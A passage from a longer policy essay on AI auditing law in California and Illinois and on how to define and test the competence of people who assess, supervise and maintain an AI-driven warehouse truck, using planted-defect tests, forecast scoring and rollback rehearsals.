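California's governor signed two AI laws on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a company to have its AI system audited, although CBS News titled its article *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The article quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, as saying that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework".

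SB 813 (GovBuddy, 2026) creates a voluntary status for auditors called "independent verification organisation". Applicants must submit qualifications that demonstrate their competence, along with the measurements and methods they plan to use. A state agency must then consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, whether its staff have "sufficient technical expertise", and whether it is independent. The law lets the agency decide what counts as "sufficient". The agency must also have a procedure for suspending auditors whose conduct casts doubt on their competence.

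AB 1405 covers a wider group. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may audit the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An assessment of the truck against IEC 61508 would probably not count as such an audit, because the standard is not a state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors register by listing any certifications they hold and describing their services and procedures. They may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the previous 12 months.

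Registration lets the state identify auditors and remove them for misconduct, but it doesn't test their competence. Certified public accountants in good standing are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules because the state accountancy board already regulates them, but their licence is not evidence that they understand machine learning.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

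| Law | Is an audit compulsory? | Competence demanded of the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | Demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks, and staff with sufficient technical expertise |
| California AB 1405 | No, but only registered auditors may do certain audits from 2029 | No test; the auditor lists any certifications and describes its procedures |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year for frontier models | An independent third party; Mondaq mentions no particular qualification |

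An earlier version of SB 813, described in a California Assembly analysis, was more specific. It would have created a state commission to oversee AI standards and allowed auditors to assess systems against "advanced" safety standards. The legislature removed the commission and the state standards in August 2026. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed their removal but still considered a separate state system for auditors premature.

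#### The November 2026 recommendations

Nine days after signing the laws, the governor brought forward some of their deadlines. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he wrote of certifying organisations "with sufficient technical expertise to objectively review AI models". According to Mondaq, the agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and open the register of auditors during 2027.

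The order also convened four experts on technology and its governance to advise on stronger rules. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. It recommends compulsory safety standards and independent checks throughout the training, development and use of powerful models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reported that licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into tests and give the state their unredacted findings.

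CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could revoke the licences of verifiers without sufficient independence or technical expertise. These are only recommendations, and the legislature would have to pass new laws to carry them out. If it does, the definition of "sufficient" will matter much more than under a voluntary scheme.

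### Should private companies verify AI systems?

California is moving towards a system in which the state would set safety standards and license private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar arrangement in 2023. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, has a version in which developers who choose to take part gain some protection from liability.

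The main argument for private verifiers is that they could build expertise faster than a government. They can pay higher salaries, work for several developers and invest in new ways of measuring safety. Competition would give them a reason to do so, and the state could withdraw the licence of any verifier that failed to uphold the state's standards. A government would then need only enough experts to supervise a few dozen verifiers, not to examine every model.

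#### Payment and conflicts of interest

The objection with the clearest precedent concerns who pays the verifiers. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares them with the agencies that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies for ratings and could go to a more compliant competitor if an analyst refused the top grade. Although the agencies had government approval, they lost business immediately if they were strict, while any penalty for leniency was years away and never large enough to threaten them.

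A simple calculation shows why choice makes such a difference. Suppose four verifiers each have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer can try all four and publish only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is

$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 59\text{ per cent}$$

If the state chooses one verifier, the chance stays at 20 per cent. Real verifiers would probably make some of the same mistakes, which would reduce the benefit of trying several, but the developer would still gain from being able to choose.

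SB 813 lets verifiers accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This prevents an obvious bribe, but verifiers can still hope to be hired again. Rif Saurous of the nonprofit evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers, CalMatters reported. Evaluators have told Bauer-Kahan that they also worry about whether companies will let them back in.

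The November report suggests that the state itself could assign evaluations to verifiers. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Either proposal would make a verifier's next contract depend less on its judgement. Scholl objects that assigning verifiers at random would also end the competition that was supposed to improve their methods.

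That objection assumes that verifiers can compete only for customers. The state could instead make them compete on competence by giving each one the same model with known defects, counting how many each finds, and assigning more work to the best. Somebody independent would have to prepare the defects and keep them secret, which also takes expertise, but far fewer people than examining every model.

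#### Scarce expertise

Licensing does not increase the number of people who can evaluate frontier models. If most of them work for the developers, verifiers will have to recruit from the companies they examine. AB 1405's 12-month restriction guards against the worst conflicts of interest, but it also keeps some of the best-informed people off the audits they know most about. A longer restriction would make verifiers more independent and probably less competent, at least for the first few years.

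The state has the same difficulty when it supervises verifiers, since it must recognise a poor audit before it can revoke a licence. A government that did all the evaluations itself would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay verifiers, but it would need many more of the people it already struggles to hire. Private verifiers therefore seem worth using if the state assigns their work, separates their pay from their findings and tests whether they find planted defects. If developers can still choose and pay their own verifiers, Scholl's comparison with the rating agencies is persuasive, and a licence would mainly give customers more confidence than the evidence supports.

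Compulsory audits can also encourage everyone to do the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that a legal requirement can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes inside a company. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, thinks strong requirements can prevent tests that are only for show. Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators publish their work so that others can judge its quality. If Lind's report on the truck were public, for example, a specialist elsewhere could read how the developers had divided their 10,000 images and point out the mistake.

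## Adapting a competence framework to learned components

Lind qualified as a competent assessor of conventional trucks under criteria that cover hazard analysis, safety cases and braking tests, but not how to divide images between training and testing. An employer can keep these criteria and add the missing subjects. The IET advises that the basic competence requirements for safety-related work still apply to AI, and that they include understanding the limits of the technology. The employer has to decide which subjects to add, how well each person needs to know them, and how to check that they do.

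### What the existing proposals ask for

The IET guide names four areas of knowledge: security, AI technology, functional safety, and the environment in which the system will operate. The employer has to assess how much competence each role needs and verify that the person in the role has it. Some users need to understand the safety case and the assumptions behind the model, while others only need to know the limits on its use, which the manufacturer can put in a manual. The truck's supervisor could learn from a manual not to use the truck outdoors, but he needs to know more to judge whether a late stop is a malfunction. The guide's advice on competence does not set a level for each area or suggest a test.

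The IET also observes that safety engineers and AI specialists rarely have experience in each other's field. Safety engineers have a long history of accidents to learn from, and some of what they learned remains only as professional habit. A data scientist may not see why the person who wrote a component shouldn't also test it, because nobody has explained the rule to her.

Adelard's report for the British nuclear regulator takes six kinds of knowledge from the current literature, all of them for operators:

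- digital literacy, the ability to use modern technology and deal with problems in it
- computational literacy, a grasp of algorithms and of how hardware and software interact
- AI and data literacy, which includes knowing how AI systems fail and recognising biased data
- linguistic literacy, an understanding of ambiguity in language, mainly for systems that work with text or speech
- ethical literacy, the ability to reason about matters such as accountability and fairness
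- knowledge of the plant and of the task itself

The truck's supervisor would have almost no use for linguistic literacy, because the truck takes no spoken or written instructions, but knowledge of the warehouse is essential. The list has no levels and no method of assessment. It also leaves out the ability to stay attentive, so the safety driver in Tempe could have had all six kinds of knowledge and still been watching television. Adelard leaves a full definition to further research.

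The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, covers more roles and applies to all ministry staff who develop or use AI. It calls for users' training to include unusual situations that strain both the person and the system, so that users learn how far to trust the system in different conditions. Staff must work under supervision until they are competent. If the ministry lacks competent people, it must bring in outsiders, who should also supervise its own staff and help them improve. Suppliers must also show that they are competent.

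However, the ministry had no set competence profiles for AI-specific roles when it issued the policy in November 2024. It left senior officers in each part of the organisation to define the roles and competences their part needed. Since then, the Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for AI practitioners, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, the ministry also promises to update its general skills framework.

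The main guidance for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Its clauses cover an AI system from safety management through data and testing to operation, but none has a heading on competence. Manufacturers use it with ISO 26262, which has a general requirement for skilled and qualified people.

A manufacturer can work out from ISO/PAS 8800 what its people must be able to do. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the standard to a camera system that recognises stop signs. One resulting requirement is that the system detect a sign in the correct location in 95 per cent of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. A safety engineer can check the 80-metre distance from the car's speed and braking. The 95 per cent figure depends on how many frames the car needs before it can respond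 safely, and on whether a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next more likely, which a machine learning specialist is more likely than a safety engineer to ask about.

Another of Hawkins's requirements is that, where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that the component must be right in more than 99 per cent of these frames, but read literally, the sentence would allow false detections in up to 99 per cent of them. An assessor and a specialist could both miss this if the assessor left the machine learning requirements to the specialist and the specialist left their wording to the assessor.

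Professional bodies are still working on their own lists. In June 2026, BCS became chair of a British consortium on AI assurance, the work of checking and demonstrating that AI systems are trustworthy. The consortium has a year to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that different assurance roles need, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). The framework may not suit the truck well. Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap* lists the skills the government highlighted as machine learning, law and ethics, data governance and technical standards, but not functional safety.

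University courses can supply some of the knowledge. The ISA Working Group counts a unit from a safety-related master's degree as evidence of an assessor's competence, but not as enough on its own.

None of these proposals comes with evidence that people who meet it make fewer mistakes. Some are too vague to test, because nobody has yet said how much AI literacy is sufficient. An employer can use the proposals as a list of subjects, but has to set the required level of competence in each and test the staff itself.

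### A competence table for the truck

The following table shows how the truck's manufacturer and its customer could set these levels. The truck is invented, no standard or regulator prescribes these levels, and nobody has tested them.

| Role | Data and its coverage | Training and evaluation statistics | Failure modes | Safety engineering | Warehouse domain | Human factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
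| Engineer who changes the model | Expert | Expert | Expert | Practitioner | Supervised practitioner | Supervised practitioner |
| Technician who maintains the truck | Supervised practitioner | Supervised practitioner | Practitioner | Practitioner | Supervised practitioner | Supervised practitioner |
| Supervisor in operation | Supervised practitioner | Supervised practitioner | Practitioner | Supervised practitioner | Expert | Practitioner |
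| Lead independent safety assessor | Practitioner | Practitioner | Practitioner | Expert | Practitioner | Practitioner |
| Reviewer at a regulator or certification body | Practitioner | Practitioner | Practitioner | Expert | Supervised practitioner | Practitioner |

The levels are the usual three from British guidance, and each applies only to the part of the subject that the role uses. The technician works alone on the camera, so he is a practitioner only in the camera's failure modes. A supervised practitioner in statistics can follow the engineer's written instructions and recognise when to ask her for help.

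Some of these levels are debatable. The engineer is only a practitioner in safety engineering, although a mistake in her impact analysis could kill someone. Another competent person checks that analysis, and the engineer can't approve her own release, so a higher level would add less for her than for the assessor. She still needs to be more competent than a supervised practitioner, because she makes dozens of small decisions that nobody checks, such as how large to make the network.

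An engineer may find it hard to reach expert level in failure modes, because there have been few safety functions with neural networks to learn from. The manufacturer could accept experience with other camera systems, such as those that count people in shops, where an engineer can see thousands of misses without anyone getting hurt. Someone at practitioner level would be easier to hire, but might check only for the failures on an existing list, and a new warehouse may produce others.

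The engineer supplies trucks to many warehouses and can't know all of them well, so someone who knows the site should check her list of situations that the training pictures should cover. The supervisor therefore needs to be an expert in the warehouse domain. He knows, for instance, that stocktakers lie on the floor to read labels on the last Friday of every month. Requiring this level of expertise makes the night shift harder to staff, and a new supervisor would have to work alongside an experienced one for some time.

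The level of statistics required of the assessor is probably the most contentious. An expert would be more likely than a practitioner to find a subtle mistake in how the developers tested the network. But few people are experts in both statistics and safety engineering, and a manufacturer that insisted on someone who was might wait a year for an assessment. The lead assessor can be a practitioner in statistics if someone else on the team is an expert.

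A regulator's reviewer should have the same level of competence, even though they see the truck only briefly, because they have less time to find a mistake and nobody supervises that part of their work. A reviewer who knew less would have to rely on the manufacturer's explanation, as the US aviation regulator did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

An assessor of competence can't check a word like "practitioner" directly, so each cell also needs criteria and evidence. For example:

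| Role and subject | What the person must do | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer, data | Name the situations in a new warehouse that the training pictures do not cover | Compare her list with the supervisor's list and with later test results |
| Technician, failure modes | Reject a camera with the wrong lens, even though its picture looks sharp | A practical exercise with six cameras, two of them unsuitable |
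| Supervisor, failure modes | Notice that a truck brakes later than usual and take it out of service | Staged late stops during normal shifts |
| Lead assessor, statistics | Work out how many independent encounters a test contains | A safety case with planted defects |
| Reviewer, human factors | Notice that a safety case relies on a supervisor who has half a second to react | An interview about a short safety case |

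### Tests for what examinations miss

Employers usually judge competence from records. The ISA Working Group lists projects in a CV, training records, qualifications, published papers and committee work as evidence. These show what an assessor has done, but a person can work on ten safety cases without anyone finding out how many mistakes they missed. The tests below give more direct evidence of competence. They suit different roles, so an employer doesn't need to use all of them for everyone.

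#### Finding planted defects

ABB already plants errors in a real project to train its assessors. To measure a candidate's competence this way, the employer needs a safety case whose defects it knows, so two or three experienced people plant 20 defects in a sound one. Some defects should concern data, others statistics, braking or the supervisor's task. The candidate gets the same time and documents as in a real assessment, but isn't told how many defects there are.

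The employer also has to count objections to sound parts of the safety case. Otherwise a candidate could find every defect by objecting to every page. The writers should decide in advance which defects are serious, because overlooking a misspelt part number matters less than overlooking that a test used the wrong camera.

Suppose Lind finds 16 of the 20 defects. His estimated detection rate is 80 per cent, but the result is compatible with any true rate in the 95 per cent interval, which runs from about 56 to 94 per cent. If his true rate were 56 per cent, he would find 16 or more defects only about 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were 94 per cent, he would find 16 or fewer about as rarely.

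The employer can reasonably conclude that Lind finds more than half of defects like these, but not that he finds at least 80 per cent. If the job requires someone who finds 90 per cent, the test doesn't show whether he is good enough. The employer could authorise him to work with a second assessor while he takes a further test.

The result is also a poor basis for ranking people. If two assessors each find 70 per cent of defects on average, their scores on a test of this size would differ by four or more nearly a quarter of the time. The employer should therefore not use this test alone to choose Lind over a colleague who found 12 defects.

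A test with 20 defects better separates very good candidates from weak ones. With a pass mark of 16, someone who finds 60 per cent of defects on average would pass about 5 per cent of the time, while someone who finds 90 per cent would fail about 4 per cent of the time. Someone who finds 80 per cent would fail more than a third of the time, so the employer should let people near the pass mark retake the test with a different safety case.

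A larger test gives a narrower interval. Finding 80 of 100 defects would give an interval of about 71 to 87 per cent, but a safety case with 100 defects would look unrealistic. The employer could instead give Lind 20 new defects a year for five years, although he may improve or get worse in that time. Even if he found all 20 defects in one test, the lower end of the interval would be about 83 per cent.

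These calculations assume that the defects are equally difficult and unrelated, which is never quite true. The kinds of defects he missed may be more useful to know than the total. If all four concerned the training and test images, and the test contained no others of that kind, the interval for his detection rate on such defects would run from 0 to about 60 per cent. The employer should then not let him judge that evidence on his own, even though his overall score was good.

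The interval also applies only to defects that resemble the planted ones. Candidates who know they are taking a test search harder than they would in routine work. An employer could reduce this problem by planting a few defects in real safety cases, with the assessors' general consent. Someone outside the assessment would have to keep a list of them and block the release until the writers had removed every planted defect.

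#### Forecasting test results

The engineer seldom learns whether her predictions about rare failures were right, but she can check a prediction about a test within days. Before each test, she states how likely the new version is to stay within each limit, such as missing no more than 1 per cent of crouching people. Lind should choose the limits, because the engineer could otherwise choose ones that make the results easy to predict.

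Her forecasts are well calibrated if events to which she gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. The employer can score them with the Brier score:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability she gave, and $o_i$ is 1 if the version stayed within the limit and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

Suppose she forecasts whether each of four releases will stay within ten limits, making 40 forecasts in all. She gives a 90 per cent chance every time, but the releases stay within only 28 of the 40 limits. Her score is 0.25, the same as if she had said 50 per cent every time. She is overconfident. If she had said 70 per cent every time, she would have had a better score of 0.21.

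Saying 70 per cent every time would make her well calibrated on these results, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which limits need extra testing. A more skilful engineer might give 90 per cent to 20 of the limits, of which 18 held, and 50 per cent to the other 20, of which ten held. She would score 0.17, and her colleagues would know which limits to test further.

Forty forecasts from four releases contain less information than forty independent forecasts would, because one badly trained version could exceed several limits at once. The forecasts mainly show whether she should consider her confidence when deciding what to test next. Even good forecasts of test results don't show that she can estimate a failure rate of one in a million hours.

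The same method can check whether a supervisor trusts the truck to the right extent, which is what the Ministry of Defence wants users to learn. The company could show him pictures of 30 situations, such as someone kneeling in a dark aisle or carrying a large box, and ask how likely the truck is to stop in time. It would then compare his answers with the results of staged encounters. If he expects the truck to do equally well in every situation, he probably doesn't know when to watch it more closely. Repeating the exercise after an update would show whether he has noticed what changed.

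#### Rehearsing a rollback

A rollback replaces a faulty version of the model with an earlier one. Adelard wants users to be able to return a system to a trusted state when it may be wrong, but having the control doesn't mean that people can use it under pressure. A rehearsal tests several of them together:

1. The organiser tells the supervisor that the current version sometimes misses people near the loading bay.
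2. The supervisor slows or stops the trucks and reports the problem.
3. The engineer chooses an earlier version and checks that it suits the present cameras and lamps.
4. The technician installs it on one truck, confirms the settings and repeats a braking test.
5. The team installs it on the other trucks, tells every shift what has changed and confirms which version each truck is running.

The organiser should include a difficulty that a written procedure would not reveal. For instance, the previous version might be the one that did badly under LED lamps. A competent engineer would refuse to restore it and would keep the trucks slow until she had a better solution.

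The organiser records how long it takes to make every truck safe and how long it takes to install the right version. Suppose the team confirms the right version on 97 of 100 trucks in 40 minutes. The other three were switched off in the charging area and would have started the next morning with the faulty version. The company can prevent this, for example by stopping any truck from moving until its version is confirmed.

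One rehearsal can't give a reliable failure rate, and a poor result doesn't always mean somebody lacks competence. If the technician spent 25 minutes waiting for a password, more training would not have helped. Rehearsals also carry some risk. The IET warns that maintenance can compromise safety, for instance if someone loads a configuration intended for a different machine. The company should therefore hold the first rehearsal with one truck in an empty aisle.

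### One person or a team

One person who knows both safety engineering and machine learning can notice problems that a specialist in only one might miss. For example, she can see that the braking calculation allows 0.1 seconds for the network to respond, but that the developers measured its response time on a faster computer than the one in the truck. She doesn't have to explain each field to a colleague, and it is clear who is responsible for the judgement. A small manufacturer can also afford one salary much more easily than two.

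However, few such people exist, and someone with broad knowledge may be less thorough in each subject than a specialist. The company also has a serious problem when she is ill or leaves. A team can combine people the company can actually hire, whose members can challenge each other.

An invented test shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a safety case contains eight defects in safety engineering, eight in machine learning and four that someone can find only by comparing the two. Lind finds 80 per cent of the safety defects and 20 per cent of the others. A machine learning specialist finds 80 per cent of the machine learning defects and 20 per cent of the others. If they work separately and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would find on average

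$$16 \times (1 - 0.2 \times 0.8) + 4 \times (1 - 0.8^2) \approx 14.9$$

of the 20 defects. One person who finds 70 per cent of every kind would find 14, slightly fewer. If there were ten defects between the two subjects and five in each subject, the team would find only 12, while the single person would still find 14.

A team is usually the better choice for an independent assessment, because it needs fewer people with a rare combination of skills. But its members have to work together where their subjects overlap. Before writing the report, they could explain each other's evidence back to one another. The employer should test each member and also give the whole team a planted-defect test.

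A small manufacturer could employ one person with both kinds of knowledge and hire an outside specialist for a few days before each release. It could also follow the Ministry of Defence's rule for outside help, under which the specialist should develop the organisation's own staff as well as do the work.

### Personal licences or the employer's responsibility

A licence would let a person do a defined kind of work for any employer, and an authority could withdraw it. The best argument for licensing overseers is that it would help people who can't judge competence themselves. A warehouse company with 12 employees may have no one who understands neural networks, but it can check a licence number. A licensed assessor would also have more protection from commercial pressure. She could tell an impatient customer that she would lose her licence if she approved the truck, and the customer would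 know that another licensed assessor had the same reason to refuse.

Letting employers decide who is competent makes it easier for an inadequate company to approve inadequate people. The IET notes that many small and medium-sized businesses are unfamiliar with functional safety but may have adopted AI that affects it. Such a business might think that its best computer programmer is competent to retrain the truck.

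The argument against licensing is that nobody yet knows what the examination should cover. A licence syllabus needs agreement on what competent people know, and it would have to change whenever the technology did. An early licence could therefore test outdated knowledge while preventing capable people from working. It would also temporarily worsen the shortage of qualified people, and existing staff would have to take time away from work to study. Some employers would stop checking whether a licence holder could do the particular job.

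The organisation's responsibility also covers things an individual supervisor can't control, such as how many trucks he watches and how long his shift lasts. If the law relied mainly on his licence, the company could more easily blame him for an accident that its own arrangements made likely.

The British government has faced a similar choice for AI assurance in general. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), the government thought the market was too immature for general requirements to certify organisations on their practices and skills. It decided to develop a profession first. In *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, BCS still treats the choice between certifying and registering its members as an open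 question. The same uncertainty about standards would affect a compulsory personal licence.

Either system would be a greater burden on small firms. Suppose training and testing a supervisor takes five days. A firm with 12 employees might need four supervisors to cover all its shifts, so it would lose 20 of its roughly 2,700 working days a year, or 0.7 per cent. A firm with 1,200 employees and 20 supervisors would lose less than 0.04 per cent. The truck's manufacturer could reduce this difference by running tests for several customers at once and lending them safety cases, test dummies and trainers.

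Licences would be most useful for assessors and contractors, who move between employers that can't observe them for long. Licences make less sense for supervisors, whose most important knowledge concerns one warehouse and one version of the truck. Until there is an agreed syllabus, employers could share test results with a worker's consent. A new employer would then know which four of the 20 planted defects Lind missed, which is more informative than knowing that he is licensed. Even if Lind has a licence, his employer should authorise him for the particular truck, as aircraft maintenance organisations do with their licensed staff.

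### When to repeat the assessment

A fixed renewal period is easy to administer because everyone can see when an authorisation expires, and nobody has to decide whether a change to the model was important enough to require reassessment. Regular assessments also catch problems unrelated to the model, such as bad habits or fading skills. A small firm can plan for the cost, and a regulator can check the dates in minutes.

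Models may change much faster than fixed reassessment periods allow for. A manufacturer that releases a new version every 90 days will release about 20 in five years. A supervisor could pass an assessment in January and be watching a truck with quite different weaknesses by June.

Reassessing people when the model changes focuses effort where their knowledge is most likely to be out of date. But if every release required a two-day reassessment of ten people, the company would spend about 80 working days a year on it. Managers would be tempted to describe every change as minor, or to postpone updates that would make the truck safer. "Model type" is also hard to define, because two networks with the same design can fail on different people, and overseers may need almost the same knowledge for networks with different designs.

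The manufacturer and its customer could combine the two methods, with a different response for each kind of change. For the truck, the rules might be:

| Event | Supervisor and technician | Engineer | Lead assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with the same camera and network design | A briefing, and a new forecasting exercise for the supervisor | No reassessment | No reassessment |
| A new camera or network design | A practical test with the new equipment | Reassessment in failure modes and statistics | Reassessment in failure modes |
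| A different kind of model, such as one that describes the scene in words | Reassessment in data and failure modes | Reassessment in data, statistics and failure modes | Reassessment in data, statistics and failure modes |
| Two years since the last full assessment | Full reassessment | Full reassessment | Full reassessment |

The two-year limit is a compromise, and the company should adjust it when it has results. If nearly everyone passes easily after two years, the company could try three. If supervisors do noticeably worse after six months without a staged failure, they need more frequent practice, though not necessarily a longer examination.

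The engineer knows the most about the change, so she should propose which row applies. Because a reassessment could delay her release, someone who isn't responsible for the release date should confirm her choice. A warehouse company that buys its trucks may have to ask the manufacturer, and if the manufacturer won't say whether it has changed the kind of model, the company should assume that it has.
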